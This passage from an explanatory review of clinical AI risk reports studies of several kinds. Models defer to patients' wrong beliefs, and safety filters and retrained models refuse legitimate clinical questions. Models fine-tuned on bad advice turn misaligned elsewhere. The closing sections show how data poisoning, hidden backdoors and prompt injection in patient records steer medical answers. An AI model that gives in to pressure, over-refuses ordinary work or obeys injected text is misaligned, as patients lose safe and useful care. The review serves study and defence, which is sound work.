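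Evidence from real products fits this account. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task and thought training was the likely reason. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, since an answer seems more helpful if it assumes the user is right.

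*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that separates sycophancy from ignorance. Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name, and earlier tests had shown that the five models in the study could match the two almost perfectly. The researchers then asked the models for advice that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. One such request would be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama models complied with 47. The larger Llama model rejected the most requests, but still fewer than half.

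Telling the models they could refuse raised rejections to 32 out of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o. When the prompt also reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs first, both models rejected 47 and gave the right reason. But whoever writes such a reminder must already know which fact is relevant, and a patient who knew that wouldn't need to ask.

Chen and colleagues also trained two of the models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear rejections. GPT-4o-mini then rejected all 100 new requests about cancer drugs, compared with 12 before, and gave the right reason for 79. The training carried over to illogical requests about singers, writers and places, which is good evidence that the fault isn't specific to medicine. But the retrained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests, even though Chen and colleagues say that the training did not lead to over-rejection.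 The models explained their refusals, but an explanation may not help a patient with a legitimate question.

### When the patient insists

In 2025 a chatbot convinced Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and they said the chatbot was wrong, but Riley agreed to the treatment too late and died of the cancer. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) begin *The Patient Is Always Right?* with his story and then test nine models for the same fault.

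Researchers rewrote 1,391 diagnostic cases in the patient's own voice. A model read each case and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then argued for a particular diagnosis over three turns without mentioning any new symptom. The patient's belief was sometimes a plausible alternative, sometimes an unrelated disease and sometimes an invented one. On average, the models made the patient's wrong belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The figure was 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed by doctors.

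| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a plausible wrong one | Adopted an invented disease | Accuracy lost on exam-style cases, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 |

The first two models in the table, which ran the free versions of the most widely used chat assistants, have almost stopped accepting invented diseases. They remain vulnerable to plausible errors, which patients are more likely to bring. Models often switched to a third diagnosis instead of keeping their own or adopting the patient's. When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. The models seem to have treated an objection as evidence of a mistake.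 Many of the changes were for the worse, since accuracy fell on exam-style cases, though changing a diagnosis is sometimes right, particularly in the harder cases, where first answers were often wrong.

Patients also resist advice to get help. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a user holds an unsafe belief, such as that a worrying symptom can wait, and presses it over five turns. The models supported the belief in 5.9% of answers when the user first asked, 58.5% after the user appealed to personal experience, and 75.7% in the last turn, when the user demanded agreement. They gave way most often when the user played down symptoms that needed urgent care. An explicit instruction to resist pressure reduced unsafe agreement over the whole conversation from 58.0% to 43.9%.

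Real patients may give up before the end of these scripts, and most of the 20 models were small or fairly old. Newer and larger models do better, but *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still gave in occasionally. A test that asks each question once would miss nearly all of these failures, because the models in *MedPRESS* usually started with the safe answer. Models also give in outside medicine. Joy and Farhan cite an earlier experiment in which models reversed 46% of their answers when the user asked whether they were sure.

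### How safety training works, and what it was meant to stop

To make a language model safer, developers usually collect harmful requests, write good responses to them, and train the model to imitate those responses. They then train it further on comparisons in which people, or another model given a list of written principles, choose the safer of two answers. This training makes the model more likely to refuse but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. Many developers also add a guardrail, a separate program that screens questions or answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

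Much safety training aims to prevent misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon. In medicine, a poisoner and an intensive care nurse may need the same facts, and comforting behaviour that is harmless elsewhere can undermine a treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress, patients relive a traumatic memory in their imagination until it becomes less distressing. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models interrupted the exercise to calm the patient, offered false reassurance and gave crisis hotline numbers during controlled exercises. They scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

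Suhas and colleagues attribute the fault to safety training. That is plausible, but results from four finished models can't establish whether safety training caused it or the models had never learned the therapy. Either way, a supportive tone is weak evidence that a chatbot is delivering treatment.

### Tests of safety training on medical requests

MedSafetyBench, from 2024, was an early benchmark for harmful medical requests. Its developers reduced harmful answers by training models on examples of safe ones, according to *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026). Ghafoor and colleagues used 900 of the benchmark's prompts, 100 for each of the nine principles in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, to test a method that needs no retraining. Two AI evaluators criticise an answer, and the model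 revises it up to five times. This cut the score for ethical violations by 89% for the better of two models.

However, the evaluators that scored the final answers had also guided the revisions, so a large improvement was almost guaranteed. The target is also questionable, because an answer passed only if it contained no recommendation that called for a clinician's involvement, and the lowest risk level went to answers with no actionable medical guidance. A model might therefore be marked down for telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

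*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a harder and more current test, called MedHarm. It has 1,100 requests in ten categories, including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and harm to a fetus. About 40% of the requests come with a professional excuse, such as preparing a toxicology report. A GPT-5 model judged the answers. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the requests, GPT-5.5 to 4.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 7.8% and Grok-4.3 to 8.7%. Grok-4.3's average hides a serious gap, because it answered unsafely in 75.5% of the cases about chemical and biological weapons, which account for roughly 83 of its 96 failures.

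Safety training therefore seems to carry over fairly well, though unevenly, to medical misuse in the strongest models. MedHarm provides much less evidence on patients who ask honest questions and get bad answers, because nearly all its requests come from people who seek to do harm or appear to.

Guardrails carried over less well. Llama Guard, a widely available one, blocked 98.6% of the harmful requests but also 7.4% of ordinary clinical questions. One blocked question was about which infusion rates of two sedatives suppress breathing in intensive care, and how clinicians can prevent this. If one medical question in 1,000 were harmful, the guardrail would block about 75 legitimate questions for every harmful one. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of ordinary questions but missed more than half of the harmful ones. Choosing between them means trading false alarms against misses, and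 a hospital whose staff routinely ask about overdoses would probably choose a different balance from the operator of a public chatbot.

### What medical fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. It changes the same internal numbers that safety training adjusted. If the new data consist of questions and full answers, with no refusals, the model may become less likely to refuse requests, even though nobody intended this. Li and colleagues compared a small general-purpose Llama model with medical versions from the same family.

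| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with concrete harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general-purpose) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

All three medical versions were less safe, but by very different amounts, so the training method must matter as well as the subject. Suhas and colleagues cite another benchmark, JMedEthicBench, which also found medical models more vulnerable, in conversations of several turns. Older, weaker evidence fits the pattern. In *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) scored 11 models on ten aspects of safety. The two medical models came last, with 0.22 and 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. They were also much less capable than GPT-4, which could explain most of the gap.

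Medical fine-tuning appears to have the opposite effect on sycophancy. In *MedPRESS*, by Manoranjan and colleagues, MedGemma agreed with patients' unsafe beliefs in 47.6% of answers, against 61.4% for Gemma 3, which shares its base model. More medical knowledge may help a model defend a correct diagnosis, but it may also give the model more dangerous information to reveal to someone planning a poisoning. A hospital or supplier that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to repeat the general safety tests afterwards, because medical scores don't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

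### Bad medical advice and misconduct elsewhere

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested whether training a model on bad medical advice changes its behaviour outside medicine. If medical risk were separate from other AI risk, the training should make only the model's medical advice worse. The researchers built on an earlier finding that training a model to write insecure code had made it hostile and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code.

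Researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of ordinary questions paired with harmful answers. One dataset contained bad medical advice, another risky financial advice and a third encouragement to take part in dangerous sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade each answer for alignment and coherence. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, so the training had not simply broken the models. The effect appeared in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than large commercial models have.

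OpenAI's researchers found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where training models on incorrect advice in a narrow field, such as health, led to misconduct outside it. Comparing the models' internal activity before and after training, they found a pattern that had become stronger. In ordinary text, this pattern was most active in the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. Their explanation is that the model learns, along with the wrong facts, to imitate the sort of character who would give such advice, and then does so in other conversations. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

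This is strong evidence against a sharp boundary around medical risk. The financial and sporting data had a similar effect, so the effect doesn't depend on medical content, and a test confined to medical questions would have missed most of the consequences. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary products, because the experimenters used data that were harmful throughout, whereas a hospital's records contain mostly sensible care with some mistakes and outdated practice. The more realistic worry is that a supplier buys or generates a large set of medical conversations and never checks the quality of the advice.

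### How far good behaviour spreads

Good training in other areas might improve how a model behaves in medicine, if training on bad medical advice can affect its behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that some good training does carry over to situations it did not cover. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

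Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if teaching reasons generalizes better than training on particular cases, but nobody can yet reliably predict how well a given method will generalize.

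Neither account concerns clinical care, so applying them to medicine is a guess. They suggest caution when a supplier trains its model on cases resembling a medical safety benchmark and then reports a high score on that benchmark. A hospital would learn more by testing the model on cases that its own clinicians wrote and the supplier has never seen.

Hallucination, sycophancy and the loss of safety training all have causes that are not specific to medicine, and training a model on bad medical advice can even make it misbehave outside medicine. In medicine these failures can lead to a death, as in Joe Riley's case, although many false statements are harmless. Whether an error is caught depends mainly on whether the model or the user proposed it. A doctor may well notice when a model invents a treatment, but a patient whose mistaken belief is confirmed has little reason to check it.

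## Clinicians and patients as the check on AI errors

Many safeguards for clinical AI depend on a person. A doctor reads an AI scribe's note before signing it, a nurse decides whether an alert matters, and a patient at home decides whether to follow a chatbot's advice. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. These safeguards all rely on *c*, the chance that someone catches an error in time. A doctor's signature on a note doesn't show how high that chance is.

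Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe findings from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found that a language model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of these recommendations, 67 (about 58%) reached the final notes. In a later randomised trial with 9,691 patients, the AI made no significant difference to treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to it. Bad advice that gets past a clinician doesn't always injure the patient, but the clinicians stopped less of it than one might expect from a rule requiring their approval.

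### Automation bias

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It usually develops through experience, because checking takes effort and finds no errors while the machine is right. People gradually look for less evidence of their own, and then have none when the machine is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the error led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

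*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on doctors. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

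AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without it and 39% with it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than a commercial product would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so they cannot reliably show how often AI errors mislead people in practice.

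The bias also applies to advice from people. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Whether explanations and training protect doctors

If doctors could see why a model reached its answer, they might notice when the reason was bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 457 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three predictions from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an image-based explanation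 with each prediction.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, a news report on the study. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Clinicians would be less accurate than with no AI if their hospital's model behaved like the biased one in more than about a fifth of cases and like the standard one without explanations in the rest.

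An explanation of this kind may show which part of an image influenced the model, but the doctor still has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, but explanations added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

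In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a biased answer from a language model did no better after reading its reasoning. Explanations seem more useful for finding faults before a model reaches patients. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma rule because they could read their model's actual workings and had time to study them.

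Training in AI evidently didn't make physicians immune to errors in its advice in a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also reviews. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received language model advice that contained a deliberate, clinically significant error in half the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

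Doctors also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, but physicians in the NOHARM study also left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore help them catch more errors but also lead them to reject more good advice.

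### When a better AI gets a weaker check

In an invented example, an AI errs in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so errors get through in 2.0% of cases. A better AI errs in only 2% of cases, but its reviewers trust it and catch 20% of the errors, so errors get through in 1.6% of cases. The table shows this example per 1,000 cases, with two variations.

| | AI errors | Share caught | Errors that get through | Cases reviewed per error caught |
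|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 50 | 60% | 20 | 33 |
| Better AI, trusting reviewers | 20 | 20% | 16 | 250 |
| Better AI, reviewers as alert as before | 20 | 60% | 8 | 83 |
| Slightly better AI, trusting reviewers | 30 | 20% | 24 | 167 |

The better AI makes 60% fewer errors than the original, but the number that clinicians and patients miss falls by only 20%. The slightly better AI also makes fewer errors than the original, but clinicians and patients miss a larger number of them. A hospital that switched to the slightly better AI after comparing only the developers' error rates would wrongly think it had made care safer.

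The last column may explain why reviewers relax. Someone who reviews 50 cases a day would catch an error more than once a day with the original AI, but only about once a week with the better one. The hospital would also lose little by ending review of the better AI. Without reviewers, it would let through 20 errors per 1,000 cases, the same as the original AI with reviewers.

Reducing human review has worked in at least one setting. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

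Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on a mammogram, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial in the review tested this idea directly, but it fits evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

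### Alert fatigue

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Alert fatigue develops when most alerts are false and staff learn that ignoring one usually does no harm. In one evaluation, the newer Epic sepsis model produced about 24 false alerts for each true one. If each alert takes three minutes to check, a nurse spends about 75 minutes finding one patient with sepsis. A nurse with other patients waiting will probably start to skip some alerts.

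Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that staff accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and that doctors respond less to repeated AI prompts during a series of colonoscopies. Having someone else screen the alerts first spares physicians but moves the work to other staff.

The usual calculation of net benefit understates the harm of false alarms. It assigns each one a fixed amount of harm, such as that of an unnecessary test. On a ward, each false alarm may also make staff less likely to respond to the next true one, so a model that scores well in evaluation can do worse once nurses have used it for a few months.

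### Loss of skill

Relying on AI may also make clinicians worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel wall for polyps, some of which can become cancer. AI software marks suspected polyps on the screen, so the doctor has less need to search. One study found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software. Over time, doctors may lose the habit of searching, and trainees may never acquire it.

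Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. According to Sánchez, doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

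This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients or in other working conditions could explain some of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were making less effort when the software was off. Six months of data from one country are weak evidence about whether the effect lasts.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

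| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their polyp detection rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, largely because the doctors who found more polyps performed a larger share of the later procedures. When the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the rate was almost the same as at the start, so there was no clear loss or gain of skill. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly.

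Pedersen and colleagues note that they measured performance after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The loss may therefore be temporary. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and the study did not count polyps under 5 mm, which are easy to overlook. A modest loss while doctors alternate between working with and without AI is still plausible. It would matter most when the software failed or missed something, because patients would then depend on the doctor's own ability to spot polyps.

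### Patients who check for themselves

A patient who consults a chatbot at home often has no clinician to review the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people make that decision. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which the participant had symptoms of a condition such as gallstones, pneumonia or bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used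 whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

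Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many users then failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users had filtered out very few of the wrong suggestions.

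The models also responded inconsistently. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and real patients might try harder. However, the participants had their symptoms written out for them, which is easier than describing a pain. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 11 of 15 people had difficulty putting bodily sensations into words for a chatbot. Many cheaper tests replace the participants with simulated patients, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better than real people, and that their success in naming conditions showed no relationship to people's success on the same scenarios. This is a reason for caution about such tests, and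 about tests of sycophancy that use scripted patients.

### Newer models and better conversations

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. Models have improved greatly since, though their advice on when to seek care seems to have improved less than their medical knowledge. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. The best model chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 answered questions about breathing problems best of the three models tested, but all three sometimes underestimated a case's urgency.

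A large trial suggests that the way a chatbot questions users affects its accuracy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people, who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app, to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and each was significantly more accurate. Their lists of five included the diagnosis that the participant reported getting from a clinician in roughly three-quarters of the cases assessed.

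Developers can therefore get much of the information patients leave out by having the chatbot take a history, as a doctor would. The trial is weaker evidence on whether patients can use the chatbot's answer, because it scored the chatbot's list rather than the patient's decision and had no group without AI.

Patients' approval is a poor substitute for that evidence. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) found that a Google chatbot made people feel better prepared for an appointment. But users' ratings of its helpfulness were unrelated to the clinical quality of its guidance. A company that relied on such ratings to improve its product might not make it safer.

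### Scalable oversight in a clinic

Hospitals face the problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, because some AI output is too plentiful to check in full and some is too difficult to judge unaided. A deterioration score recalculated every 15 minutes produces 96 results a day for each patient, and a language model may be better at diagnosis than the doctor who has to approve its answer. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can't improve on it by overruling it whenever they disagree, so they need some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

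A doctor is responsible for each patient, so they can't check only a sample of an AI's recommendations, as a company can when it looks for errors to fix in a model's next version. The doctor may also have only minutes to decide.

With the patient present, a doctor can check a model's answer by asking another question, examining the patient or repeating a blood test. If the doctor has time to do this, the new evidence can expose an error that rereading the answer would not reveal. Patients at home know their own symptoms but often can't tell which ones matter.

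Close human supervision is possible but labor-intensive. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), human safety supervisors watched every conversation between urgent care patients and AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, live and never had to stop one. This result is encouraging, but a hospital that supervised every conversation this way would save little staff time.

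One proposal from AI safety is to have a second model criticise the first one's answer, so that the person only has to judge specific objections. In the NOHARM tests, review by a different model worked slightly better than self-review. In the invented example, if a second model caught 60% of the better AI's errors and the trusting reviewers still caught 20% of the rest, about 6 errors per 1,000 cases would get through instead of 16. But models that learned from similar text may miss the same errors. If the second model could never recognise half of the errors, and caught 60% of the others, about 11 would get through.

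A second model can also cause alert fatigue. If it wrongly objected to 5% of correct answers, staff would see 49 false objections and 12 true ones for every 1,000 cases. Review by a second model is worth trying in medicine, but a hospital should count the model's false objections as carefully as the errors it catches.

### What meaningful oversight requires

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work arguing that a clinician can serve as a check on AI only if they have the knowledge and information to judge its output, the attention to do so, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to step in. A junior doctor with 200 AI-drafted messages to approve before lunch may be fully qualified to judge them but lack the time.

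Sánchez recommends that doctors list possible diagnoses before they consult the AI, so that they have something to compare with its answer. This is harder when software offers suggestions during a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and reported a sign of over-reliance. In a study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, automation bias fell when the system withheld some recommendations.

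Hospitals also need to measure whether oversight works. They can easily record how often staff reject the AI's recommendations, but the rate is hard to interpret. As Sánchez notes, a rate near zero could mean blind acceptance or an excellent model, and a high rate could mean careful review or alert fatigue. A more direct test is to give staff practice cases that contain known AI errors and count how many they catch. Regularly testing staff without AI would reveal any loss of skill. Patient-facing chatbots can be tested in trials that score what ordinary people decide to do after using the chatbot.

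Automation bias and alert fatigue arise wherever people supervise machines, so medicine can apply lessons from aviation and AI safety. Both problems let the AI's errors reach patients, though they do no harm when the AI is right. The experiments suggest that clinicians often miss wrong advice, especially when it is hard to verify, and that patients are an even weaker check. A regulator that accepts human review as a safeguard should therefore ask for measurements of how often reviewers catch the AI's errors under normal working conditions.

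## Attacks, and failures shared across hospitals

The errors described so far are unintentional, but people can also cause errors on purpose. A hospital's usual measurements are then a poor guide to the danger, because developers estimate the probability of a wrong output from ordinary cases, while an attacker chooses the case and often the wrong output too.

Clinical AI is open to the same kinds of attack as other AI. Data poisoning corrupts the material a model learns from. Prompt injection adds text to something the model reads, such as a document, to change its answer. An adversarial image is one altered, often invisibly, to make software misread it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from outside healthcare, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, since fixed, that could have let a specially written email expose a company's data without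 the user clicking on anything.

### Corrupted training data

Language models learn from more text than any team of experts could read, so false medical claims can get into the training data unnoticed. To measure how much damage a small amount would do, Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset and examined the resulting models. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the study. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 0.001% of the training data (one million of 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words) with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%.

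The 4.8% increase is modest, but the difficulty of detection is more worrying. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that the most popular open benchmarks failed to reveal the poisoned models. A model that gives false answers about vaccines can still score well on questions about the rest of medicine.

The researchers also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the malicious content. A hospital would also need to know how many correct answers the check wrongly flags. Somebody has to keep the database up to date, or the check may flag correct answers about new treatments.

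Privacy rules often lead hospitals to run an openly available model on their own computers, and somebody may have tampered with that model before the hospital downloaded it, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. They cite research from Anthropic in which hidden behaviours survived the main kinds of safety training. A hospital therefore can't count on training to remove hidden behaviours, and needs to know where its model came from and who has changed it.

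### False text in a patient's record

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether an attacker could make chatbots recommend unsafe treatment. They ran 12 scripted consultations three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without prompt injection. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 normal ones. In 75 of the manipulated conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later.

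The researchers also tested three leading models of the time on one case, in which the patient was pregnant and the attack promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, since even five successes are compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The test also assumed that the attacker could already alter a patient's messages on their way to the model, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would happen.

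General defences help some models more than others. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested four on 13 mostly older models. When the false text was in a document the model consulted, a combination of filters cut severely harmful answers from 26.6% to 9.4% for MedGemma 27B. For Meditron 70B, another medical model, it cut them from 53.1% to 37.5% but raised refusals of harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%. The harm rates are probably overestimates, because the researchers counted an answer as unsafe whenever the grading model failed to return a valid score, which happened in 27% of gradings.

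Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, explain why general filters work poorly on medical records. Most filters look for text that gives the model an order, but a false passage can read like a colleague's opinion. In one example, a note citing an expert consensus changed a system's advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from giving a preventive drug to offering reassurance. The table shows how often an attack turned a correct answer into the attacker's chosen one, for a single model and for teams of models that discuss each case.

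| Defence | Single model (Qwen) | Team (Qwen) | Team (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Detector that blocks suspicious records | 18.3% | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| Filter that removes suspicious text | 14.3% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Sakib and colleagues designed the last defence, which copies the way doctors write notes. It separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A model then checks whether the findings support each judgement, and the system answers again without the unsupported judgements. The defence changed accuracy on records without an attack by less than one percentage point.

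The check accepts the findings as given, so a forged laboratory result would pass. Attackers who rewrote their text after seeing the system's answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The check can also discard good advice that the model lacks the information to confirm, which might include a specialist's note about a rare disease. On the hardest questions, adding a correct note raised a system's accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the check brought it back down to 52%.

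### Altered images and insurance fraud

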